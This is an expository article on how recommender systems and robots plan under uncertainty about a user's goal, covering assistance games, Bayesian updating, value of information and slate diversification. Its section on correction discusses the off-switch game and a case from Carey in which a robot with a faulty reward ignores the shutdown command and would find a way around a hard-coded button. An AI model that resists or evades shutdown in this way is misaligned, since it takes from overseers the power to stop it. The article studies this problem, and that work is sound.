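# Planning for several possible user goals or training one policy: recommender systems and robots compared

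## What it means to plan for several possible goals

An agent that plans under goal uncertainty can serve a person without a complete statement of what the person wants. It keeps a list of goals the person might plausibly have, assigns a probability to each, and picks the action with the best prospects across the list. The alternative is to train one policy beforehand and run it. Designers can use either approach for recommender systems, which select films, goods or articles for a user, and for robots that work around people.

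### One request, two goals

Suppose a subscriber to a film service types "something light for tonight". Her request fits two goals. Under goal A, she wants a cheerful film of any length. Under goal B, she wants a short film of any mood because she has to be up early. The catalogue has a cheerful musical of nearly three hours, a bleak 75-minute drama and a pleasant 95-minute comedy.

An agent that uses a single estimate of what "light" means picks the likelier reading, A, and recommends the musical. An agent that plans for both goals rates each film under A and under B, weights the ratings by how probable each goal is, and may well recommend the comedy. A network trained to take the whole session as input recommends whatever tended to work during training after a similar opening. If she skips the musical, the skip becomes part of the next input, and the network may then recommend a shorter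 film, although the program contains no list of goals.

A *goal*, written θ, determines how good each outcome is for the user. Here it has two possible values, but elsewhere it may be a destination folder, a dish, or a set of weights that trade speed against comfort. The agent cannot observe the goal. A *belief* is the agent's probability distribution over goals, also called the *posterior* once the agent has taken evidence into account. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to an action. A *user model* gives the probability of each thing the user might do, given a goal, so the agent can use a click or a sentence as evidence about the goal.

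*Planning* means computing actions from a description of the problem. In an interview with Filan (2021), the AI researcher Dylan Hadfield-Menell described it as taking in a Markov decision process (MDP) and producing a sequence of actions that earn high reward. An MDP is the standard description of a sequential choice. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse of planning, inferring from observed actions the reward that would explain them.

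The film request supplies the numbers for one update. Before she types anything, the agent gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. The user model holds that a person with goal A would type these words with probability 0.6 and a person with goal B with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the matching probability and rescales so that the results add up to one:

P(A | request) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6

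The belief is now 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and it serves as the prior for her next action. Suppose the agent shows her the musical anyway and she skips it. Under the user model, the probability of a skip is 0.3 if her goal is A and 0.9 if it is B. Multiplying these by the priors gives 0.18 and 0.36, and dividing each by their sum lowers A to one third and raises B to two thirds.

What the agent learns from the request depends on the user model. If the model had given the request a probability of 0.5 under both goals, the agent would have learned nothing from it. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, estimate these probabilities by counting how often a user takes each action in each state when pursuing each goal. Counting is slow, so they start by assuming that people act nearly optimally. Under this assumption, the probability of an action is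 proportional to exp(K · Q), where Q is the value of taking that action and then pursuing the goal as well as possible without help, and K sets how strongly the person favours the better actions. Observed behaviour then gradually overrides the assumption.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) varied how much competence a robot assumed in a demonstrator. In a simulated navigation task, the robot had to infer a reward from a demonstrated path. Its losses were smallest when it assumed a level of competence between random and perfect. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the path. One that expected perfect behaviour also did badly, because many different rewards share the same best path and the demonstrator could no longer signal which one she had.

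### Three designs

"One trained policy" can mean a program that never adjusts to its user or one that adjusts all the time, so it helps to distinguish three designs.

A *single-goal policy* is a policy computed or trained for one estimate of what the user wants. It stores that estimate, or only the resulting network weights, and doesn't record how uncertain the estimate was. At decision time it maps the current observation to an action with one table lookup or one pass through a network. The estimate needs to be good when the policy is trained, because only retraining can correct it. In the film service, the policy might have been trained to assume that "light" means cheerful simply because more subscribers meant that.

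A *history-conditioned policy* is also one trained policy, but its input is the whole interaction so far. A common form is a recurrent network, which keeps a memory state and updates it with each new observation. It stores its weights and that state, and each decision takes one forward pass. Training requires a large number of episodes, each with a goal drawn from some distribution and a real or simulated user who pursues it. The network must earn reward in these episodes only by inferring the goal from the user's behaviour.

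Such a network can learn to do something close to Bayesian inference without being programmed to. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) attributes this to training on many sampled tasks, which approximates the expected loss over all the hypotheses and so turns a hard inference problem into curve fitting. The network's memory state comes to act as a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that omits nothing relevant to the decision. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested this on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal computations were similar enough that one kind of agent could approximately simulate the other.

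Those are small problems for which researchers can calculate the right answer. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) states the conditions for the general case: the network must be expressive enough, and the optimisation must find the global optimum. There is no practical way to confirm the second condition for a large network.

*Belief planning* means choosing actions by computing their consequences under each plausible goal, weighted by the belief. The agent stores the list of goals, the current belief, the user model and a model of how the world responds to actions. In the assistant that Fern and colleagues built, two operations alternate. After each user action the program updates the belief by Bayes' rule, and then it scores every available action, including doing nothing. The basic score of action a in state s is

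H(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ | history) · Q_θ(s, a)

where Q_θ(s, a) is the value of taking a and acting optimally for θ from then on. For the films, let the musical be worth 1 under A and 0 under B, the drama 0 and 1, and the comedy 0.8 and 0.7. With the belief at 0.6 and 0.4 the musical scores 0.6, the drama 0.4 and the comedy 0.76, so the agent shows the comedy. Had one film been the best under both goals, the belief would have made no difference to the choice.

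This score is an approximation that assumes all doubt about the goal disappears after the next action, so an action that is useful only for what the agent learns from it, such as a question, gets no credit. When the belief is spread over many goals, doing nothing often scores best. Fern and colleagues therefore allow a search on top of the score, in which the agent simulates its own action, a goal drawn from the belief, the user's likely reply and the resulting belief, and repeats this to a chosen depth. The computation required grows exponentially with the depth. In their experiments, the search improved performance slightly.

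Belief planning can start with little training if somebody supplies its models. A program can learn the user model and the frequency of each goal by watching people, but Fern and colleagues saw no clear way to learn which goals are possible, because the data contain actions but not goals. They suggested that a designer can often write a useful list of goals, even if it is incomplete.

### The assistance game

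So far the user has been a source of evidence, but she also acts, and may choose her actions with the agent in mind. An *assistance game* describes both roles. It is a two-player game in which a person and an agent share a reward that only the person knows at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game by a set of world states S, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, the probabilities of moving between states, a set Θ of possible reward parameters, a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), a prior over the initial state and θ, and a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. The game begins by drawing θ from the prior. Both players know the prior, but only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, act, see each other's action, and receive the same reward. The robot should help the person get what she wants, not adopt her tastes as its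 own. If she wants coffee, the robot should make it for her, whereas a robot that copied her reward would try to drink the coffee itself.

The difficulty is that an action has no fixed meaning in this game. In a toy example from the same paper, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, whereas one that sees a mixed pair will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making the mixed pair therefore loses her 0.02 at first but gains her 4.1 later. In the optimal equilibrium, the person makes the mixed pair for every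 θ from 41/92 to 51/92, whereas a person who ignored the robot would make it only when θ is exactly 0.5.

How much a mixed pair should change the belief therefore depends on the person's whole policy, including what she would have done with other goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) identifies this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games. Because of this dependence, fixing the user model greatly simplifies the problem.

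1. In the full game there are two unknown policies, one for the person and one for the agent, and the value of either depends on the other.
2. The designer fixes the person's policy as a user model, π_H(a_H | s, θ): in state s, with goal θ, she takes action a_H with this probability. She is now part of the environment, like a die with known odds.
3. The agent's action therefore leads to a next state with a known probability, which combines the physics of the world with a draw from the user model. Only one decision-maker remains.
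4. One thing is still missing from the agent's view, namely θ. The full state is the pair (s, θ), of which s is visible and θ is hidden and constant, and the person's actions are observations that carry information about θ.
5. A sequential decision problem in which part of the state is hidden is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The belief over θ, together with s, summarises everything relevant in the history, so the agent can plan over pairs of state and belief.

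*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a study of a building assistant in the video game Minecraft, credits this equivalence to Shah and colleagues (2020) and calls the result an assistance POMDP. The POMDP defines the best policy but not how to find it, so a designer can plan with an explicit belief or train a history-conditioned policy on the same problem.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reduce the problem to a POMDP without fixing the person's behaviour by imagining a coordinator who instructs both players before the person sees θ. The hidden state stays small, but at each step the coordinator must choose a rule that assigns the person an action for every possible goal. With five actions and ten goals, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, almost ten million. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement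 Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the person has full information. However, real people do not follow a coordinator's instructions, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper.

Fixing the user model avoids that fiction, but the model can be wrong. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested recurrent assistants with simulated people who were still learning which options give the most reward. Assistants trained with the correct model of the person reduced the losses of most of these learners, but assistants trained as if the person already chose almost optimally could do worse than no assistance.

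### Where the framework came from

The single-agent version is the older one. In a 2006 paper with the same title as their later journal article, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues defined an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden part is the user's goal. They tested it with twelve people who played two simple computer games. They assigned the goals themselves because the model assumes that a goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and in earlier informal trials people had changed their minds halfway through.

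The 2014 article renamed the model a hidden-goal MDP and added a desktop assistant that suggests three folders to a user looking for a file, which is effectively a recommender. It also proved that exact planning remains PSPACE-complete even when the outcome of every action is certain. PSPACE-complete problems have no known fast general solution, so the working assistants relied on the shortcut score.

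Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2016, models the person as a player instead of part of the environment, which gives her a reason to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that he regards it as the simplest base case of a wider class of assistance games. Later work has relaxed some of its assumptions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preferences change between rounds, provided the sequence is fixed before play begins. It proves that learning has fundamental limits without this condition.

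The framework applies to any kind of machine. A recommender observes queries, clicks, ratings and viewing times, and acts by displaying an item on a screen, or a *slate* of several items from which the user picks. A robot observes camera images, its own joint positions and the movements or commands of people nearby, and acts by moving itself and other objects.

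## When keeping several goals in mind changes the decision

An agent can hold a probability distribution over possible goals and still make the same choice as an agent without one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) identified the basic case in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they used an expert's behaviour to compute a probability distribution over the rewards the expert might be pursuing. If the agent maximises expected reward and will learn nothing more about the goal, its best policy is the one that is optimal for the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities.

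### Planning for the average reward

The proof takes a few lines. Write γ for the discount factor and R_θ for the reward under goal θ, and assume that the world responds to the agent's actions in the same way whatever the goal is. The value of a policy π under goal θ is

V_θ(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · R_θ(s_t, a_t) ]

An agent with belief P should choose the policy with the highest average of these values. Since π leads to the same states and actions with the same probabilities under every goal, the average can move inside the sum:

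Σ_θ P(θ) · V_θ(π) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t · R̄(s_t, a_t) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_θ P(θ) · R_θ(s, a)

The right-hand side is the value of π in an ordinary MDP with reward R̄. Because the equality holds for every policy, the same policy maximizes both sides. A designer can therefore average the rewards once, solve the MDP and discard the distribution over goals.

Planning for the average reward differs from planning for the most probable goal. The average still contains the gains and losses that would follow under less likely goals, whereas a planner that commits to the most probable goal drops them. Suppose the belief is again 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. One action suits A, another suits B, and a third is a compromise. The right action scores 1 and the compromise scores 0.55 under either goal. The expected scores depend on what a wrong action does:

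| Choice | A wrong action scores 0 | A wrong action scores −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Act for A | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Act for B | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Compromise | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Learn the goal, then act | 1 | 1 |

If a wrong action scores 0, both planners act for A, so the belief makes no difference. If it scores −2, the planner that relies on the most probable goal still acts for A and loses 0.2 on average, while the planner that uses the average reward takes the compromise action and gets 0.55.

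That second result is weaker support for belief planning than it seems, because the designer can work out the averages beforehand and train an ordinary policy on them, which will compromise without storing any probabilities. Unequal errors are a reason to consider several goals when designing a policy, but keeping the belief while the agent runs helps only if one of the proof's assumptions fails.

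### Information that has yet to arrive

The weakest assumption is usually that the agent will learn nothing more. Let U(a, θ) be the score of action a under goal θ, and let o be an answer the agent might get to a question. The *value of information* is how much better the agent's later decisions are expected to be because of what it learns:

VOI = Σ_o P(o) · max_a Σ_θ P(θ | o) · U(a, θ) − max_a Σ_θ P(θ) · U(a, θ)

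The first term is the expected score if the agent chooses after hearing the answer, and the second is the highest expected score it can get by choosing now. With a correct user model, the difference is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer, and it is zero if no answer would change the choice. The agent should ask when the difference is larger than the score it loses by asking.

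A question that reveals the goal raises the expected score to 1. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the score by less than 0.4 when a wrong action scores 0, or by less than 0.45 when a wrong action scores −2. The heavier penalty raises this threshold by only 0.05 because the compromise already protects the user from most of it. An agent that treats A as certain expects a score of 1 without asking, so it assigns the question a value of zero. An agent that stores only the average reward cannot compute the question's value.

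The reliability of the answer matters more than one would guess from these figures. Suppose the user's reply points to the right goal only 80% of the time. Asking is then worth 0.2 if a wrong action scores 0, but only about 0.01 if it scores −2. In the second case, acting for B after a reply that points to B is worth only 0.18, so the agent compromises anyway. Acting for A after a reply that points to A is worth 0.57, barely more than the compromise. When mistakes are heavily penalized and a safe compromise exists, a question that gets an unreliable answer is hardly worth interrupting the user for.

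Sometimes the agent learns the goal regardless of what it does. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) give the example of an empty restaurant that expects a range of customers. Until somebody orders, the kitchen should prepare for many possible dishes. They prove that the value of a policy in such a problem has two parts, the average reward the agent collects before the goal is revealed and its ability to pursue that goal from the state it has reached by then. If the revelation is delayed indefinitely, the second part vanishes and the agent can again do no better than maximize average reward.

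An agent that must act before it knows its goal may not need to keep updating a belief about that goal. If it learns the goal with a fixed probability p at each step, Turner and colleagues show that the best policy until then is the solution to an ordinary MDP. The reward in state s is (1 − p) times the average reward plus p times the average value of acting optimally for each goal from s, and the discount factor is (1 − p)γ. The agent can follow one precomputed policy until it learns the goal and then switch. It does need to track a belief when evidence about the goal arrives gradually, especially when its own actions determine what it learns. For example, a film service may pick a film partly to find out what the subscriber likes.

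*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two ways of using such evidence. In reward learning, the system first estimates a reward from human feedback and then optimises the estimate. In assistance, a single policy both learns and acts, so it can weigh what an action would teach it against what the action would accomplish. It can start with work that all the plausible goals have in common and put off a question until the answer affects the next step. A reward-learning system has to ask about everything that might matter before it acts. By the average-reward result, though, assistance has no advantage over reward learning if the user gives no feedback once the agent starts acting.

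### Risk and several options at once

The proof also fails for a risk-averse agent, but at a different step. Moving the average inside the sum works for expected reward, but not for an agent that cares about the spread of outcomes. Suppose an agent values each score by its square root, and a wrong action scores 0. Acting for A is still worth 0.6 to this agent, but the compromise is worth √0.55, or about 0.74. The agent therefore prefers the compromise, even though its average reward is 0.55 and that of acting for A is 0.6. A robot that guards against the worst of several plausible goals needs the distribution over goals for the same reason.

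A list of options also rewards an agent for keeping the goals apart. If the user picks the best item on a slate, the slate is worth

E_θ[ max_{i in slate} U(i, θ) ]

If there are two places to fill and a wrong item scores 0, the two items with the highest average scores are the one for A and the compromise. Together they are worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.82. The items for A and B are together worth 1, although the item for B has the lowest average of the three. Average scores for single items do not show which items succeed under the same goal. Averaging over whole slates instead would keep the theorem intact, but the number of slates grows quickly with the catalogue. A recommender can cover both goals by showing two films at once, but a robot arm can move in only one direction at a time.

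### The difficulty of exact planning

Exact belief planning is too slow for most problems of practical size. Predictable outcomes usually make a POMDP easier to solve, but they don't help with the hidden-goal problem that Fern and colleagues studied, because the person's choices can introduce as much randomness as unpredictable outcomes would. Their proof constructs a user whose actions give no useful evidence about her goal until the episode ends. They call such problems pathological and point out that most people's actions soon reveal their goals.

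In one class of problems, a simple rule limits how many offers of help the user will refuse. Before each user action, the assistant offers to help with one possible action. The user accepts whenever that action suits her goal, and an unsuitable offer leaves her no worse off. Opening a door ahead of someone and suggesting a folder are both examples. The rule is to offer the action that suits the largest share of the goals still consistent with her behaviour. Each refusal then eliminates at least half of the remaining probability, so a goal with prior probability p can lead to at most log₂(1/p) refusals.

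With 1,024 equally likely folders, the user refuses at most ten suggestions. In general, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. If the assistant uses a wrong prior, the bound rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true prior and the assumed one, which is zero when the two match. Assuming that all goals are equally likely keeps refusals to at most log₂ of the number of goals, even if the assumption is false. The rule needs no lookahead, but its guarantee holds only if wrong offers are harmless, as an unwanted folder on a screen is. This condition may not hold for a robot arm that swings towards the wrong cup.

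In July 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* offered a way to avoid planning over beliefs when the same kind of exchange repeats many times. In each of T rounds, the person sees her current goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant observes the reward but never the goal. It keeps no list of goals and needs no user model. It runs a separate learning routine for each action the person might take, and updates that routine only in rounds where she takes that action.

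The benchmark is the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant. Over T rounds, the algorithms earn at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of that pair's total reward, minus a shortfall that grows no faster than T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. If the person and the assistant agree beforehand on a code in which sequences of the person's actions stand for assistant policies, the shortfall grows only as √T. Over 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the shortfall from 1,000 to 100.

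An assistant policy gives the person a menu of action pairs, from which she takes the best one for her goal, much as she would from a slate. Each added pair helps less as the menu grows, so an efficient algorithm can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share over time unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most computer scientists doubt.

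These guarantees require a lot of the person, who must also run a learning algorithm. The algorithm works out a good pair of policies from her past goals, follows her half of the pair, and changes course rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. The assistant must see the true reward in every round, and clicks are a poor substitute if people click on things they later regret. The theorems cover repeated exchanges of one action each. The paper leaves open long interactions under one fixed goal, the usual situation for a robot helping with a single job.

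### When the belief is wrong

Laidlaw and colleagues name intractable planning and the difficulty of modelling human users accurately as the two obstacles to larger assistance games. A system's belief about the user's goal is only as accurate as its list of possible goals and its model of the user. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's prior probability by the likelihood of the user's actions under that goal, so a goal that starts at zero, or is missing from the list, stays at zero whatever the user does.

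Suppose the film service's subscriber actually wants a documentary, which is not on the program's list of goals, and she skips three long, cheerful films in a row. With the earlier skip probabilities of 0.3 under A and 0.9 under B, each skip triples the odds on B. The odds rise from 2 to 3 to 2 to 1, then 6 to 1, then 18 to 1, so the program assigns a 95% probability to her wanting a short film. More skips like these would raise that probability further. An agent could look for a warning sign, such as behaviour that is improbable under every goal on the list, but that check would miss this error because three skips are quite probable under B.

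Even when the list of goals is complete, an error in the user model can do similar damage, as it did to the assistants in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) drop goal inference, arguing that it is hard when the candidate goals are numerous or difficult to identify. They instead train the assistant to increase the person's control over her surroundings. This assistant cannot settle on the wrong goal, but it also ignores good evidence about what the person wants.

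### Uncertainty as a reason to accept correction

Some researchers also value a belief over possible goals because it can make an agent willing to let people stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot considering one action. The person knows the action's value to her, U, but the robot is uncertain of it. The robot can act without consulting her, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

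If the person stops the action exactly when its value, U, is negative, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than acting immediately or switching itself off. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Suppose U is 1 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of −0.2 and switching off has a value of 0, but waiting has an expected value of 0.6 because the person allows the good action and blocks the bad one. The robot preserves the off switch because her decision gives it information about U.

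The argument weakens when people make mistakes. A self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues express the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C)

π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, and the slope π′ indicates how closely her decision follows the action's value. C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The robot defers to her when Δ is positive, so it defers more readily if it is uncertain and she is discerning.

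*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any belief and any rate of human error. Suppose, for example, that U is 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, with p above one half, and that the person makes the wrong decision with probability ε. Acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − ε, so the robot should wait only if ε is less than 1 − p, meaning that the person errs less often than the robot would by acting. This threshold is 40% at p = 0.6 and 1% at p = 0.99.

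Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces what it can do for its user, and that the loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their model assumes the robot can learn only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

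The more serious objection is that the argument depends on the robot's model being right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a robot chooses between a safe path worth 1 and a risky path worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. A sign error in the programming gives one robot in ten the formula 2 + 52θ instead. That robot values the risky path at either 2 or 54, so it takes that path whatever the person does, even though it has the correct prior over θ and updates it by Bayes' rule.

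In the 5% of runs where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, which is more than the 2 she can earn at most. A shutdown button on the risky path does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it will gain by ignoring the command. The earlier theorems do not cover this robot, since they assume that its posterior over θ is correct.

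Carey then considers some repairs. If engineers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command, the person can order the safe path and shut down any robot that takes the risky one, for an expected value of 0.9. However, a robot that can find a way around the button will use it. A large reward for shutting down makes the sound robots shut down too. Compensating the robot for the reward it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the button reduces its reward, but fails if avoidance brings even a trivial benefit. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module, because designers are unlikely to get an entire prior and reward model right.

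The positive results are narrow. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent in an assistance game shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: the agent can infer the problem's hidden variable with certainty, it controls its own shutdown, the person never requests a shutdown when continuing would be better for her, and the agent knows everything she has observed apart from the hidden variable. A household robot would often fail the last condition, since its owner may have seen something in the next room that the robot hasn't.

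Defending the approach, Hadfield-Menell told Filan in 2021 that assistance games are mainly an analytical tool. He did not claim that building one into a system would by itself reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, because inference methods at the time could not track the kinds of uncertainty such a system would need to track. He thought the games were useful for directing research, particularly toward estimating uncertainty about what people want.

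*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) accepts much of the objection and changes the design. Its setting includes an off action, after which the reward is permanently zero, and an action that lets the agent replace its reward with a large constant. Across problems of this kind, no agent that maximises one expected stream of reward can meet all five standard criteria for *corrigibility*, or openness to correction. The paper instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. This design no longer relies on uncertainty about the goal alone to make the agent defer.

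Another reply changes how the robot interprets the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, also from July 2026, considers a person and a robot who are building a shape together and have two blocks left. Shape X needs both blocks at the side, while shape Y needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct placement scores 1 and each wrong one −1. The person places first. If she wants X, she must place her block at the side, but if she wants Y, she can start with either position.

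If the robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone and picks at random between two equally good placements, a block at the side has probability 1 under X and 1/2 under Y. Seeing a block there raises the robot's probability for X from b to 2b/(1 + b), which is still below 1/2 if b is below 1/3. The robot then completes Y whatever she does, even if it assumes that she is perfectly rational.

The paper's robot instead assumes that the person anticipated how this simpler robot would respond and chose her move to steer it. Someone who wants Y would then start on top, so a block at the side can only mean X, and the robot becomes certain of X whatever its starting belief. The main theorem requires that each goal has its own best signalling actions, which no other goal shares, and that signalling never reduces the task value the person gets. If both players are also perfectly rational in the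 limit, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole game. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

The paper's example calculates the robot's beliefs without testing any users, so it doesn't show whether real people signal in this way. We can use the reward table to estimate how much a wrong assumption would lower the robot's score. If the prior for X is 0.2, the new robot scores 2 every time with a person who signals. With a person who places blocks as if she were alone, it scores 1.2 on average, because half the people who want Y start at the side and get X. The simpler robot would average 1.6 with the same person. In response to doubts about the user model, the paper argues that the new robot is more responsive even when the model is inaccurate, since a person who learns the convention can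 get either shape, whereas the simpler robot gives someone who wants X no way to get it.

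## Recommending by list and by question

When a user's goal is uncertain, a recommender can show her several items at once or ask her a question. Both take little effort on a screen and rely on an estimate of how likely each goal is.

### Covering several goals at once

For a user who needs only one good item, the value of a slate is the expected value of the best item on it. Suppose goals A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each item suits one goal, satisfies a user who has that goal with probability 0.7, and is useless to everyone else. The slate has two places. Two items for A both fail a user with goal A with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chances of success are

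Two items for A: 0.5 × (1 − 0.09) = 0.455

One item for A and one for B: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

The second item for A adds 0.105, because it helps only if the user has goal A and the first item has failed. The item for B adds 0.21.

Sometimes both places should go to the likelier goal. If there are only two goals, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, two items for the likelier goal succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.91 = 0.728, while one item for each succeeds with probability 0.70. If an item satisfies its own goal with probability v, the second place should go to another goal only when that goal is more than 1 − v times as probable as the leading one. At v = 0.7 this threshold is 0.3. The first case passes it because B is 0.6 times as probable as A, but the second case doesn't because the ratio is only 0.25. Poor items raise the threshold. At v = 0.1 it is 0.9, so both places should go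 to A even in the first case.

Web search engines face the same choice when a query has several meanings. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, give the example of "Flash", which may refer to the Adobe Flash player, the adventure hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. For a query q, they look for the set S of k documents that maximizes

P(S | q) = Σ_c P(c | q) · [1 − Π_{d in S} (1 − V(d | q, c))]

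P(c | q) is the probability that the user means category c, and V(d | q, c) is the probability that document d satisfies her if she does. The product is the probability that every document in the set fails to satisfy her. Suppose 60% of users want the Flash player and the official site satisfies 95% of them. A second site just as good would add only about 0.03 to the total. If another meaning has probability 0.1, a page that satisfies 70% of the people who intend it would add 0.07. A proportional rule would still give the Flash player six of the ten places on the page.

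Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, so Agrawal and colleagues fill the page one place at a time:

1. Give each category a weight equal to its probability.
2. Add the document with the highest weighted chance of success.
3. Multiply each category's weight by the probability that this document fails a user who wants that category.
4. Repeat until the page is full.

In the example with three goals, the first item reduces A's weight from 0.5 to 0.15. The second place then goes to B, the third to C and the fourth to A again. Apart from rescaling, the third step is Bayes' rule. The algorithm updates its belief as if the user had seen and rejected every item so far, although she has seen none of them yet.

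This procedure finds the best set if every document suits only one category, and otherwise achieves at least 63% of the best possible value. It can fall short when a document suits several categories. Suppose there are two equally likely meanings and three documents. The first document satisfies 80% of users under either meaning. The second satisfies everyone under one meaning and nobody under the other, and the third does the reverse. With two places to fill, the procedure picks the first document and then one of the others, which satisfies 90% of users. Picking the second and third would satisfy everyone.

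The formula also assumes that two documents for the same category fail independently, but films of the same kind may well fail to satisfy the same people. In the example with goals at 0.8 and 0.2, committing to one goal is better only if the second item satisfies at least 58% of the users with that goal whom the first one did not satisfy. If it satisfies half of them, committing scores 0.68 and the mixed slate is better.

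Agrawal and colleagues report that their algorithm outscored three commercial search engines on measures they had adapted to reward covering several meanings. The result supports considering several goals when composing a page. It is weaker evidence for keeping a belief about each user, because P(c | q) can be the same for everyone who types the query, in which case an engine could compute the page once and store it. An engine may not even need the categories. Agrawal and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm by Radlinski, Kleinberg and Joachims that learned varied rankings from clicks alone. Once one result has satisfied the people who want a given meaning, similar results get fewer clicks and the algorithm moves them down.

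### When the best list is also the best question

When a user clicks an item on a slate, the click also answers the question "Which of these do you prefer?" Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, proved that the best slate to recommend is also the best slate to ask about, where a question's value is the expected value of the item recommended after the user answers.

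The film service from the first section shows why one might doubt this. The musical is worth 1 under goal A and 0 under goal B, the drama 0 and 1, and the comedy 0.8 and 0.7. The program assigns probability 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Suppose it asks the subscriber to choose between the musical and the comedy. She picks the musical if her goal is A and the comedy if it is B, so her answer reveals her goal and the program can recommend the ideal film, worth 1. As a final recommendation, the same pair is worth only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, so a good question can be a mediocre slate.

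But there is always a slate that does both jobs at least as well. If the user always picks the item that is best for her, the argument takes four steps:

1. Take any slate as a question. For each answer the user might give, find the item with the highest expected value given that answer. For the musical and the comedy, these items are the musical and the drama.
2. Put these items on a new slate. Whatever the user's goal is, the new slate contains the item that the program would have recommended after her answer, and she can pick it or something better. Showing the new slate is therefore worth at least as much as asking the old question and then making a recommendation.
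3. Any slate is worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the program can simply recommend the item she picked.
4. No question can therefore beat the slate that is worth the most as a recommendation.

The musical and the drama are together worth 1, both as a recommendation list and as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier later restated the result in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries: There Is No Exploration/Exploitation Tradeoff!* The result also makes computation easier, because finding a good slate is a simpler problem that an algorithm can approximate by adding one item at a time.

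The result applies only to planning one question ahead, with slates and questions of the same size, and leaves out the effort of reading a longer list. It also assumes that users make no mistakes, which is not true of real people. In the exponential user model from the first section, written here as exp(value/τ), a higher τ means more random choices. At τ = 0.5, a subscriber with goal A picks the musical over the drama 88% of the time, but over the comedy only 60% of the time, because the musical and comedy are close in value. Asking the user to choose between those two, which was the perfect question for an error-free user, now reveals little. Viappiani and Boutilier give worst-case guarantees for two models of such errors, but the exact argument no longer holds, since the user may pick the wrong item from the new slate in the second step.

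### Learning a taste through questions

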